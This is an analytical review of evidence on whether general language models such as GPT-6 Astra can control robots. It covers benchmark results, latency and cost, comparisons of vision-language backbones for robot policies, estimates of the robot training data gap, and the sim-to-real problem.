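Toropov's explanation is that the program was good at finding the right object but could only handle situations that somebody had anticipated. It failed almost every time on oddly shaped objects such as clamps. This is weak evidence against hand-designed modules, the approach Goldberg recommends, because a language model wrote the program in a few evenings, and a team that worked on clamps for a month would presumably have done better. The trial compared two uses of the same language model and included no VLA,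 so it gives no direct evidence that Astra had overtaken robot models.

The same is true of Ember-0, a harder physical test that best shows how quickly the models improved. XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, has two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks, 30 times each, on six identical workstations. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The success rate for picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%.

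GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope and to unfold a T-shirt on this test. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. Cloth and rope are hard because they change shape whenever the robot touches them, so a plan can quickly become outdated. The success is more surprising because the robot had no sense of touch and waited more than ten seconds between groups of movements. It also weakens the idea that general models can only handle rigid objects such as blocks and bowls. The RoboColiseum results predate GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap in manipulation may have been smaller by December.

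### A humanoid that can play the piano but not load a dishwasher

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) presents a November test called AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1. The benchmarking firm had previewed a version with physical robot arms, AA-Robotics v0.1, in October. The November test used a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands and a head camera. Language models worked as coding agents, writing and running programs to control the robot. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes per task with a different room, lighting, layout and details, starting each from a fresh copy of its files.

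GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, their scores were 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7.

Astra's results varied widely by task. It succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Like every other model, it also walked to its goal without disturbing a package in all ten navigation episodes. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six: making a chess move, carrying a box to a shelf, pouring water through a coffee dripper, watering plants, loading a dishwasher and loading a washing machine.

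The last two are the jobs people most often want a home robot to do. Over 90 episodes, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and none finished with any laundry in the drum.

The models almost certainly weren't balancing the robot joint by joint when they got perfect walking scores, although Artificial Analysis describes the arrangement as direct control. In July, Berman and colleagues had found that no model could get the same type of humanoid to its feet. A sudden jump to flawless walking by every model, including weak ones, suggests that a ready-made controller handled the walking. If so, the walking scores mostly measure that controller. The piano, abacus and conveyor results are better evidence about the language models, because stronger models scored higher on them and the robot has to aim its hands precisely.

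These scenes also help check for memorisation. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November and the test on 25 November, so the model is unlikely to have trained on them.

### Minutes and dollars

A model can score well and still be so slow that few people may want to use the robot. GPT-6.2 Astra took an average of 10.1 seconds to produce its next movements in XDOF's trials, down from 15 seconds for GPT-6 Astra. Nvidia measured 18.56 seconds for GPT-6 Astra when it controlled the robot directly. The older VLA π0 needs 73 milliseconds for the same step, so the general models take roughly 140 to 250 times as long.

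Chen Boyuan, the founder of a Chinese robotics company, told an audience in September that picking up a cup with Astra could take 40 minutes to an hour. A joint report by the AI company SenseTime and several partners describes a robot that took more than four hours to put a pen in a pen holder, at a cost of $55. Xu Huazhe, who founded a robotics company and teaches at Tsinghua, notes that people who share videos of Astra's robots often speed them up 16 or 32 times. Xu says Astra is slow partly because it thinks for about as long about an easy movement as about a difficult one.

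Easy jobs cost much less than hard ones. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports that RoboCurve's tests cost $0.94 per run with GPT-6 Astra and $2.12 with Claude Fable 5.1. On RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark on physical robots, the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Most of that money goes on failed attempts, since a single attempt costs about a tenth as much. A model that succeeded more often would therefore cost much less per completed task, even if each attempt cost the same.

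For now, though, a factory that already has a working VLA would have little reason to replace it. SenseTime and its partners tested Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks and eight physical platforms, and concluded that it was broadly competent at robot tasks but clearly not yet ready for practical use. Roboticists seem to have taken a similar view. Somebody polled more than 100 researchers at IROS, a large robotics conference in Pittsburgh around the start of October. About a third thought robotics research was finished, but the largest group regarded the new models as tools.

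### What a ninefold gain means

The claim that language models have overtaken robot models rests mainly on the Robot Intelligence Index, which places policies tested on different benchmarks on a single scale. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, published the November version on the 23rd. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first and Claude Fable 5.2 second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Nine of the top ten policies had come out in the preceding three months.

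The scale works like the Elo ratings of chess players. The difference between two policies' ratings gives the odds that one outscores the other on the same benchmark, and every 400 points multiplies those odds by ten:

odds = 10^(difference in rating ÷ 400)

π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, has a rating of about 1250, and GPT-6.2 Astra has 2051. The difference is about 800 points, which gives odds of about 100 to 1. The formula converts other leads in the same way.

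| Lead in rating points | Odds of outscoring the rival | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 152 | 2.4 to 1 | 71% |
| 382 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Playground reports that relative capability rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, and 2.4-fold in the twelve months before that. In rating points, those gains are about 382 and 152, so the leading policy gained about 2.5 times as many points in three months as in the previous twelve.

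"Nine times" refers to the odds of scoring higher, not to how many more tasks a robot completes or how much faster it works. Even a narrow win counts as a win. Suppose one policy completes 12% of the tasks on every benchmark and another completes 10%. The first would win every comparison and its rating would be far higher, but both would fail too often to be useful in a kitchen.

The share of tasks that a policy can do reliably is closer to what a buyer would care about. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% by November. Progress on this measure also accelerated sharply, but more than half the tasks remained below the 80% threshold. Even 80% would be too low for a home robot handling plates, since it could drop one in five.

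Precision, the weak point in September, improved most. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but found that the leading model's odds on them have risen 21-fold since then.

The ninefold figure depends on very few models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 of the points within eight days, which by the formula is a fivefold gain in odds. From GPT-6 Astra until then, the leading model's odds against π0 had stayed near 20 to 1, even though the leader changed three times. Playground rated GPT-6.2 Astra only six days after its release, and the rating may change as more results come in. Two releases so close together are firm enough evidence that the leaders changed, but a much weaker basis for projecting the rate of gain forward.

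Within a day of its arrival, GPT-6.2 Astra also topped a separate ranking based on physical trials with a cheap arm called the SO-101, according to 量子位. This makes it less likely that Playground's result is an artifact of its method.

### Did these models learn from robots?

Wang Qian and other roboticists object that developers may have trained these models on robot data without saying so. If they did, the autumn's results would show that a very large model can learn to control robots from robot data, as people who build VLAs have always believed. The results would not necessarily show that skill at language carries over to movement.

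OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", a phrase too broad to show whether the training included robot data. Vedder thinks it included teleoperation recordings. OpenAI had the means to make them, since it rebuilt a robotics team in 2024 and is developing its own humanoid.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine Fortune that at the start of 2026 the company's researchers expected to build robot control on work such as its video generator Sora, but then found that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, worked directly. If that account is accurate, GPT-6 Astra wasn't the product of a deliberate robot programme. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that OpenAI has since disbanded the separate robotics team and moved its researchers into the main research group. But the company was also under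 pressure to cut costs before a possible share sale, which gave it a reason to believe that its general model could already do the team's work.

Astra's abilities could also come from training that goes beyond text but involves no robots. Some Chinese practitioners suspect that OpenAI paid large numbers of people to build three-dimensional models and label paths through space. Others credit reinforcement learning on programming tasks in virtual environments, where a model learns about geometry by writing code and checking the result, according to 徐. Either explanation would fit the launch, where OpenAI showed a car transmission that Astra had modelled.

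Playground's data are the best outside evidence, and they suggest different answers for September and November. Across the 21 language models in the index, those that are better at programming are usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. A coding agent controls a robot by writing code, so we would expect this pattern if a general skill transferred to robots. Models released before October, including GPT-6 Astra, mostly sit close to that trend. Astra was startlingly good at controlling robots mainly because it was so good at programming, and its performance can be explained without secret robot data.

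Coding scores predict the robot ratings of the November leaders less well. They underestimate GPT-6.2 Astra by 382 points and Claude Fable 5.2 by 190. These gaps hardly change when the prediction also allows for a broad measure of general intelligence. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose only from 79 to 86, but the robot rating rose 317 points. From Google's Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose only 70 points.

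Playground believes that some developers have begun fine-tuning their models for robot use, which seems the most likely explanation. The models above the trend come from OpenAI and Anthropic, while new models from other developers, such as Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro, are near it. But a model that was much better at judging distances in pictures would also land above the trend, even without robot data. Tests of programming and general intelligence are a poor guide to that ability, and Berman and colleagues had shown in July that a simple measurement aid could multiply success on a robot arm. Playground accepts that public results can't identify the cause.

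Even if Astra was trained on robot data, its achievement would not be trivial. Xu Huazhe's team split the bottom of a flower's stem so that the two halves splayed out and wouldn't go into the vase. Astra had the gripper pinch the halves together and then push the stem in. On an unfamiliar robot, it responded to the arm bumping the table by raising the hand. These are anecdotes, but a policy that only reproduced recorded movements would be unlikely to do either.

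The objection therefore weakens the strongest claim, that progress in language alone will produce robot control, more than it weakens the claim that general models will end up controlling robots. Developers could settle the matter by training the same model with and without robot data and publishing both scores. Outsiders have to rely on smaller models whose training they can inspect.

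## Does a better language model make a better robot model?

Only OpenAI can retrain GPT-6 Astra with and without robot data, but many of the VLMs used as backbones for VLAs are free to download. Researchers run a similar comparison on these by training different backbones on the same robot recordings and seeing which robot does better.

The answer so far is mixed. A backbone pretrained on web data makes a far better robot model than the same network trained from scratch. But among backbones that are already competent, the best at answering questions is often not the best at controlling a robot.

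### From words to movements

A language model produces text as a series of tokens (words, pieces of words or numbers), choosing each from a fixed list. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) got a language model to move a robot by turning movements into tokens too. They divided the range of each quantity, such as how far the gripper moves sideways, into 256 equal bins, and the model output the bin numbers. One of their two base models already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so they used those for the bins. In the other, they reassigned the 256 least-used tokens to represent the bins.

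A training example then looked like any other question about a picture. The question was what action the robot should take to carry out an instruction, and the answer was a string of bin numbers. The team mixed these examples with ordinary web data because policies trained on robot data alone performed worse in new situations.

RT-2 could put objects on a particular number or icon, although the robot recordings it was trained on contained no such instructions. When prompted to reason in steps, it chose a rock as an improvised hammer. Web data helped it make that choice, but it had learned how to pick objects up from recordings of Google's teleoperators, and its physical skills did not go beyond the range of those recordings.

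Bins are a coarse way to describe movement. If a gripper had a 20-centimetre range of movement, each bin would cover about 0.8 millimetres, which is close to the error that Goldberg says can make a robot drop a glass. Producing the numbers one after another also takes time. Even the five-billion-parameter version of RT-2, far smaller than the 55-billion-parameter one, produced only about five commands a second.

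*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) replaced the strings of numbers with a separate network called an action expert. The backbone is PaliGemma, an open VLM with three billion parameters. The action expert has 300 million and starts untrained. It combines the backbone's processing of the images and instruction with the robot's joint angles and produces a chunk of 50 movements, enough for one second at 50 Hz.

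The expert learns through a method called flow matching. During training, the software takes a recorded chunk of movement and blends it with random noise:

mixture = τ × recorded movement + (1 − τ) × noise

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The expert receives the mixture and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recording. To control a robot, it starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps, each in the direction it predicts. The result is a continuous movement with no bins. The random start is useful when a task has several good solutions. A person might grasp a plate by its left or right edge, and a policy that averaged the two would close its gripper on the middle.

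Later versions protect what the backbone has learned. In *π0.5* (2025), information flows from the backbone to the action expert but not back. The training method in *π∗0.6* (2025) also stops the expert's errors from altering the backbone, which instead learns from a tokenised version of the movements.

### What web data leaves out

A VLM has learned from huge numbers of captioned pictures of plates, phones and dishwashers. It can plausibly find the phone on a cluttered table, match the word "mug" to the right object, and infer that the phone shouldn't go in the dishwasher. But captions rarely describe how hard a hand squeezed, when the fingers first touched the glass, or how the plate began to slip. Black and colleagues write that these models understand physical interaction only through abstract descriptions.

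If so, a better VLM should help a robot recognise things and follow instructions, but help less with force, timing and contact. It could even be a worse backbone if the features useful for describing a picture differ from those useful for acting on it.

### One method, nine backbones

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this with nine open VLMs in *VLM4VLA* (January 2026). The researchers came from Tsinghua University and Alibaba's Qwen team, which made six of the models tested.

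Each VLM received one extra token at the end of its input. Information about what to do accumulated in this token as the model processed the picture and instruction, and a small added network turned that information into a sequence of movements. The additions made up less than 1% of each model, so most of the difference in scores should come from the VLMs themselves. On each benchmark, every model was trained on the same recordings with the same settings, and received one camera image and no joint readings.

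The team avoided flow matching because its random starts made the scores too noisy. When they ran one π0 policy repeatedly from the same scene, its success rate varied by up to 20% in either direction.

All the tests ran in simulation. In Calvin, a policy attempts chains of five tabletop tasks in a scene with unfamiliar colours, and its score is the average number of tasks it completes per chain. For SimplerEnv, the policies learned from recordings of a physical arm and then made 24 simulated attempts at each of four tasks. In Libero-Long, they made 50 attempts at each of ten longer household tasks.

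| Backbone | Parameters (billions) | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv | Libero-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.096 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.142 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| PaliGemma 1 | 2.9 | 3.506 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.0 | 3.406 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 3.8 | 3.856 | 48.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 4.4 | 3.943 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.057 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
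| Qwen3VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.035 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3VL-30B-A3B | 31.1 | 4.075 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

Pretraining clearly improved performance. When Zhang and colleagues started Qwen2.5VL-3B from random values rather than its pretrained weights, its Calvin score fell from 3.856 to 1.381 and its SimplerEnv success rate fell from 48% to about 16%. Two other backbones had similar drops.

A VLM's general ability was a much worse guide to robot scores. Zhang and colleagues compared these scores with each VLM's results on general tests, such as answering questions about images. The correlation was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on Libero-Long. Kosmos-2, a small model that is good at linking words to parts of a picture, came last on Calvin but first on SimplerEnv, where the largest Qwen model came last.

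With only nine models, the two negative correlations are compatible with no relationship or even a moderate positive one, so they don't show that general ability hurts. The measure of general ability is also rough, because PaliGemma and Kosmos-2 lacked results on many of the tests and the team approximated their scores. Even on Calvin, the correlation partly reflects a gap between model families. All six Qwen models beat the other three, but the smallest Qwen model did best.

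Kosmos-2's first place is fragile too. It succeeded in 58 of 96 SimplerEnv attempts and the largest Qwen model in 43, a gap that chance could produce fairly easily among nine models. Its lead came from one task, stacking a cube, which it managed in 7 of 24 attempts and no Qwen model managed once. It would have come fifth on the other three tasks combined. But the largest Qwen model would still have come last, so there is no sign that size helped.

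*GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compared three backbones on physical robots to choose one for its own VLA, and the results were similarly uneven. The version with Gemma 4, the largest at 8.5 billion parameters in total, did best at clearing a desk and picking up fruit. The version with PaliGemma 2, the smallest at 3.5 billion, was the only one that ever folded a shirt, succeeding in 30% of attempts. Most of the tests involved only 10 to 20 attempts, the versions used different image resolutions, and the Gemma 4 version had an easier desk test. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about size, but it suggests that the uneven rankings aren't limited to simulators.

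### Seeing for description and seeing for action

Zhang and colleagues traced much of the problem to the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns pixels into features for the language layers. They kept the encoder's values fixed while the rest of the model learned from robot recordings. This lowered Qwen2.5VL-3B's Calvin score from 3.856 to 2.855 and PaliGemma 1's from 3.506 to 0.495. Fixing the word embeddings, the model's stored representations of individual tokens, made almost no difference.

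That comparison alone doesn't show that the language side is unimportant, because the language layers could still learn in both cases. It also doesn't show what the encoder lacked. The encoder may only have needed to adapt to simulated images, which don't look much like photographs from the web.

A second experiment addressed both objections. The team trained Qwen3VL-4B to predict a physical arm's movements from real camera images, then built policies from it with the vision encoder frozen. Success on SimplerEnv rose from 27.6% to 45.7% when the extra training had changed the encoder, but only to 28.0% when it had changed just the language layers. The extra training used real images both times, so the encoder must have been missing something about action as well as about simulated images.

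The benefit nearly disappeared when the encoder was trained along with the policy. Success rose only from 56.3% to 59.4%, or three more successes in 96 attempts. Developers who already train the whole network would therefore gain little from this remedy.

*Look Before Acting* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found another sign that VLAs use vision poorly. The researchers erased the parts of the image showing the robot arm and the object it was handling, at different depths inside three VLAs. This badly damaged the predicted movements when done in the early layers but made little difference in the deepest ones. The deep layers may be making too little use of the image, or the earlier layers may already have extracted what they need from it. The first explanation has some support, because when the researchers fed features from a separate vision model into the deep layers, the resulting policy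 beat earlier methods by 9% in simulation and 7.5% on physical robots.

Zhang and colleagues tried seven ways of teaching a VLM more about robots through questions and answers, the format it already knows. The exercises included pointing to a location, judging distances and predicting whether a robot would succeed. Every resulting model scored slightly lower on Calvin than the backbone it started from, even though the models generally improved at the exercises and one improved by 60% on its own test.

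Training tasks closer to the robot's movement seem to work better. *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026) describes training a VLM to assess possible grasps before turning it into a robot policy with the same VLM4VLA method. A two-billion-parameter backbone with this training did better on LIBERO than an eight-billion-parameter one without it. Across that range of sizes, making the backbone larger barely changed the success rate.

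### A backbone that does help

*Beyond Data Scaling* (August 2026) seems to point the other way. It trained Qwen3-VL-4B further on open recordings from several kinds of robot to produce a new backbone, VLAct, and compared it with the original. Each backbone had an identical new action module, the same recordings of the test tasks and the same training budget. The paper reports that changing only the backbone's weights raised success rates by 7.6 to 21.4 percentage points.

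Some of their own comparisons show smaller gains. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, VLAct reached 80.5% with 50 recordings per task, compared with 61.7% for the original. With 550 recordings per task, its lead shrank to 4.3 points in tidy scenes and 2.5 in varied ones. A better backbone apparently helps most when task recordings are scarce.

The gains carried over to physical robots. In ten attempts at each of five two-armed tasks, including folding a towel, VLAct averaged 72%, compared with 44% for the original.

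The researchers had found that ordinary training on robot data can make a backbone less reusable. A backbone trained with only one type of action module worked well with that type and poorly with others. They therefore trained VLAct with three types at once, so that the backbone had to represent movement in a form all three could use. To protect what the model had learned from the web, they also mixed in captioned pictures and froze the vision encoder and the lower half of the language layers.

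Zhang and colleagues warned against freezing the encoder, but the VLAct team froze it only in this middle stage, then trained the whole network on the final task. Freezing the encoder and lower layers during that stage raised later success on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO, by 3.7 points. Training on movement can therefore help outside the encoder too, so calling the encoder the single bottleneck is too strong.

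### How both findings can be true

Zhang and colleagues compared backbones by their ability at general tasks, while the VLAct team varied how much a backbone had learned about movement. The original Qwen model hadn't seen the extra robot recordings, so VLAct's lead over it is evidence that robot data and a careful way of training on it help. That is no reason to expect the same gain from a Qwen model that is only better at answering questions.

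The LIBERO-Plus results support this reading. When the testers moved the camera, VLAct succeeded 73.9% of the time, compared with 47.0% for the original model. When they reworded the instructions, VLAct succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the original. VLAct was a better backbone overall, but it had lost some of the original's ability to handle language.

Still, a VLM has to reach a basic level of ability first. In *VLA Foundry*, Mercat, Keh and colleagues (2026) built VLAs at the Toyota Research Institute with two backbones and the same action module design. One backbone was Qwen3-VL-2B, and the other was a much weaker model the team had trained from scratch. Its language model scored 26.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would get 25%. On 16 simulated tasks, the Qwen version beat the team's best from-scratch version by an average of 23 percentage points.

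The Qwen version also got more out of the robot data, performing better when trained on many tasks together than on each task separately, while the version with the weaker backbone performed worse. In this comparison, replacing a weak backbone with a competent one made the robot model much better. Most of the VLMs that Zhang and colleagues compared were probably already competent.

Robot makers therefore can't choose a backbone from a general leaderboard. According to *TokenPB* (2026), a backbone's suitability depends on its general skill, but also on its architecture, training data and the abilities that matter for a robot's body. In practice, developers have to build the policy and test it, as the GigaBrain team did.

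### Are robot models only weakly tied to frontier models?

In a Substack essay, the writer Amelia Michael argues more broadly that advances in frontier models, the most capable general ones, don't usually lead to better robot models. Robot makers use small, open VLMs, such as the three-billion-parameter model in π0 and the seven-billion-parameter one in Figure's Helix. These can already identify objects and interpret commands, so the VLM usually isn't what limits the robot.

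She is right about what robot makers use. Physical Intelligence's backbone grew only from three billion to four billion parameters between π0 and π0.6, while its action expert nearly tripled, from 300 million to 860 million. *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (November 2026) still built on π0.5, whose backbone is the three-billion-parameter PaliGemma.

Bigger models may still help, despite the preference for small ones. Black and colleagues chose PaliGemma partly for convenience and partly because a small model can keep up with real-time control, but they say any pretrained VLM would fit their design. The *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) notes that large backbones can improve instruction-following and generalisation but take a lot of computation to run on a robot's own hardware. So part of the weak coupling between language-model quality and robot performance comes from computing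 limits, which engineers may be able to relax.

In *Leap-VLA*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate that the meaning of a scene changes about once a second, while reactive control needs 20 to 50 updates a second. They ran the backbone only every two seconds and let the action expert reuse the backbone's output between runs. Without special training, success on one set of LIBERO tasks fell to 61.4%, because the expert was relying on outdated information about the scene. Giving the expert fresh visual input from a small, fast vision encoder and training it to allow for the age of the backbone's output brought success back up to 95.5%.

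A design like this could make much larger backbones practical, since they wouldn't have to run at the speed of the arm. Yang and colleagues used a small backbone, so they didn't test whether a larger one would improve results enough to justify using it.

The evidence only partly supports the claim that the VLM isn't the bottleneck. Further improvement in language and general question answering did little for robot control, but the VLM's vision encoder produced features that were poorly suited to it. A frontier developer that found a way to train models to judge positions and contact from pictures could help robot makers a great deal, if the improvement also reached the small models they use.

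Progress in frontier models can reach robot models through small open VLMs, because Google and Alibaba make both kinds of model. But only some of that progress seems to carry over. The GigaBrain team tried the newer Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, then chose the older PaliGemma 2.

Michael's argument holds up better for robot models than for robots in general. GPT-6 Astra and its successors bypass the small backbone by controlling the robot themselves. She had allowed for this and named a start-up, Waddle Labs, that was already trying to connect LLM agents to robots. For VLAs, none of these studies ran the most direct test of her claim, which would be to train a frontier model and a small VLM on the same robot recordings and compare them as backbones. Even the largest model in VLM4VLA, with 31 billion parameters, uses only about three billion for each token.

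## Is there enough data to train robots the way language models were trained?

Whatever its backbone, a VLA learns to move from recordings of movement, which are far scarcer than web pages. By the best-known estimate, the largest collection of robot data in 2025 was about 100,000 times too small. The estimate is a useful warning, but it is far too sensitive to what one counts to be a good forecast. Companies have since found a quick way to record people doing chores, so the argument is now largely about how much robots can learn from those recordings.

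### The 100,000-year data gap

In August 2025 Goldberg wrote, using a figure from Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators had taken several months to produce. At roughly one year of data per year, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much data for a robot model as ChatGPT had.

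Text alone gives nearly the same answer. Suppose a language model trains on 15 trillion tokens, each token is worth three-quarters of a word, and a person reads 238 words a minute without ever stopping:

15 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 11.25 trillion words

11.25 trillion words ÷ 238 words a minute ≈ 47 billion minutes ≈ 90,000 years

The one-year figure is also about right. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* reports that Physical Intelligence gathered about 10,000 hours of robot data in a year for its first model, π0, equivalent to about 1.14 years of round-the-clock recording.

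The 100,000-year wait, though, assumes that nobody ever adds robots. A fleet of 10,000 robots recording 16 hours a day would collect thousands of years of data every year:

10,000 robots × 16 hours × 365 days = 58.4 million hours ≈ 6,700 years

At that rate, the gap would close in 15 years. Such a fleet would be expensive but not absurd. Figure says it has built more than 350 of its latest humanoids and can now finish one an hour, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). At that pace, running day and night, it would take about 14 months to build 10,000 robots. Finding operators could be harder, since controlling the fleet remotely would take at least 20,000 people, split between two eight-hour shifts.

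### What is a year of reading worth?

Reading time is a poor measure of how much a model learns from data, and counting each number in a robot's commands as a token is no better. A person reads about 14,000 words in an hour. In the same hour, a robot arm that receives seven numbers 50 times a second receives 1.26 million numbers. If each one counted as a token, recording 15 trillion tokens would take about 1,400 years, rather than the 90,000 years estimated from reading time. But this count includes many near-duplicates, because commands a fiftieth of a second apart are nearly identical.

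The size of the gap also depends on which language model robots are supposed to match. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, according to Potter. Reading them at the same speed would take 1,800 years. GPT-3 was much less capable than current models, but it could attempt a wide range of tasks, and a robot with comparable breadth would be a large advance.

Repetition, however, makes robot data less useful. Vedder calls the web a "novelty pump" because almost every new page contained something new, so language models kept learning instead of memorising. A robot that folds the same towel a thousand times in the same room supplies much less new information. An experiment by Lin and colleagues, summarised in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024), supports this. For policies that each learned one task, the variety of objects and places in the training data mattered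 more than the number of demonstrations.

A robot can learn a single task in a familiar place from very little data. The start-up Generalist recorded between two and about 80 hours of data for each task in one set of demonstrations, all in its own offices, according to The Robot Report. Researchers at the University of Maryland reached an average success rate of 92.5% on four physical tasks with 30 minutes of human demonstrations for each, and 75% with 15 minutes, according to the university's computing institute, UMIACS.

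A thousand jobs at 80 hours each would come to about nine years of recordings. A general-purpose robot would therefore need little data if skills learned in an office carried over to a stranger's kitchen. Nobody knows how much more data that transfer takes, and we can't estimate it from the 100,000-year figure, because that figure comes from text.

### Where the recordings come from

According to *UT Austin朱玉可：人形机器人的数据困局怎么破？* (陈, 2026), Yuke Zhu, who leads a robotics team at Nvidia, described the supply of robot training data as a pyramid in a June 2026 talk. Human video forms the wide base, synthetic data the middle, and recordings from real robots the small peak. Zhu recommends using all three, because recordings from real robots are scarce and the more plentiful data fits robots poorly.

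Teleoperation sits at the peak. The recordings come from the robot that will do the work, so they contain only movements it can make, along with the exact position of every joint. But each hour of recording requires paying for a robot and an operator, and Potter points out that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching. Their movements come out clumsy, and only a fraction of the recordings are useful. The supply has still grown. Scale AI, a company that sells training data, gathered more than 100,000 hours in less than a year from human-operated and autonomous robots, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. That is about ten times what π0 had.

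People can collect training data without a robot by carrying a handheld device that records a gripper's motion as they do ordinary chores in any home they can enter. *RDT2* collected over 10,000 hours of these recordings for a model meant to run on different robot arms without retraining. However, because a human arm moves the gripper, a recording may include a reach or a twist that a particular robot can't reproduce.

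Video of people is the largest source of training data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, stacking or folding. But 2D video doesn't give the exact 3D position of each finger, and Goldberg doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon have made a start with VideoManip, a system that estimates the motion in ordinary videos and converts it into movements for a robotic hand. The hand then carried out several physical tasks, according to CMU Robotics Institute's *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data*.

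Companies can avoid part of the problem by paying people to film their own hands at work. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app that receives 30 minutes of such video every second, or 4.9 years of video a day. At that rate, a year of collection would yield about 1,800 years of video, the same as the reading time for GPT-3's training text. Figure has paid contributors $15 million for 16 million videos, a little under a dollar each. It plans to expand a hundredfold, which would let it collect 100,000 years of video in about seven months.

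These are raw uploads. Figure discards poor recordings, screens for fraud, and removes clips similar to ones it already has, but it doesn't say how much remains. Each 1,000 hours covers 116 different places, an average of nearly nine hours per place. That is far more varied than data from a teleoperation centre, but much less varied than 1,000 hours of unrelated web pages. Ordinary video also doesn't record how hard a hand pressed or which motor commands would produce the same result on a robot.

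Whether a robot model can use this video may depend on what else it has learned. In a Substack essay, Levine argues that more capable models are better at telling substitute data from real robot data, so less of what they learn from the substitute transfers. Results from his own company were more hopeful. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested VLAs trained on human video together with varying amounts of robot data. The human video helped only once the robot data covered enough scenes, tasks and types of robot. With that coverage, adding the video nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the human recordings.

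Physical Intelligence also found that, without robot pretraining, the model's internal representations of human and robot examples formed separate clusters. The clusters overlapped more as the robot data became more varied. This suggests that, for now, robot data makes human video more useful instead of competing with it. It doesn't refute Levine, because a still larger model might separate the two again.

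A robot can also generate data by practising. Levine notes in *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data* that most systems still learn from demonstrations, but that newer methods let them improve from their own experience on the job. This data reflects real physics and includes the robot's own mistakes, which a skilled human demonstrator seldom makes. But practice can't run faster than real time, somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt, and the robot needs a reliable way to tell whether it succeeded. It also has to succeed sometimes before it can improve. Goldberg would collect such data from robots that already do commercial work.

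### Why a simulated glass is easier to hold

Simulation would solve the data shortage if skills learned there carried over to physical robots. The drop in performance from simulation to physical robots is called the sim-to-real gap. It is much smaller for walking than for handling objects, partly because of friction.

Suppose two fingers press on opposite sides of a glass, each with a force *N*. Friction can support at most 2*μN*, where *μ* measures how well the surfaces grip. The glass therefore stays up only if

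2*μN* ≥ weight of the glass

A 300-gram glass weighs about 2.9 newtons. If the coefficient of friction *μ* is 0.5, each finger in a two-finger grip has to press with at least 2.9 newtons. If the glass is wet and *μ* falls to 0.2, each needs 7.4. A policy that learned to squeeze with 4 newtons in a simulator set to 0.5 would hold the simulated glass but drop the wet one. The simulator could still look realistic, because a camera can't show the value of *μ*.

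Contact also magnifies errors of shape and position. A half-millimetre error in a gripper's position makes no difference in empty air, but it can add a large force once the gripper touches something stiff. Goldberg adds that objects deform slightly and that friction varies with microscopic features of a surface, which engineers can hardly measure, let alone model for every plate in a kitchen.

Developers partly get around this with domain randomisation, which varies properties such as friction and weight across many copies of the simulation so that the policy has to work in all of them. Figure used this method to train the balance network in Helix 02. 陈 reports that Nvidia's SONIC project trained a whole-body humanoid controller for 9,000 hours of processor time, equivalent to thousands of years of robot experience, and then ran it on a Unitree G1.

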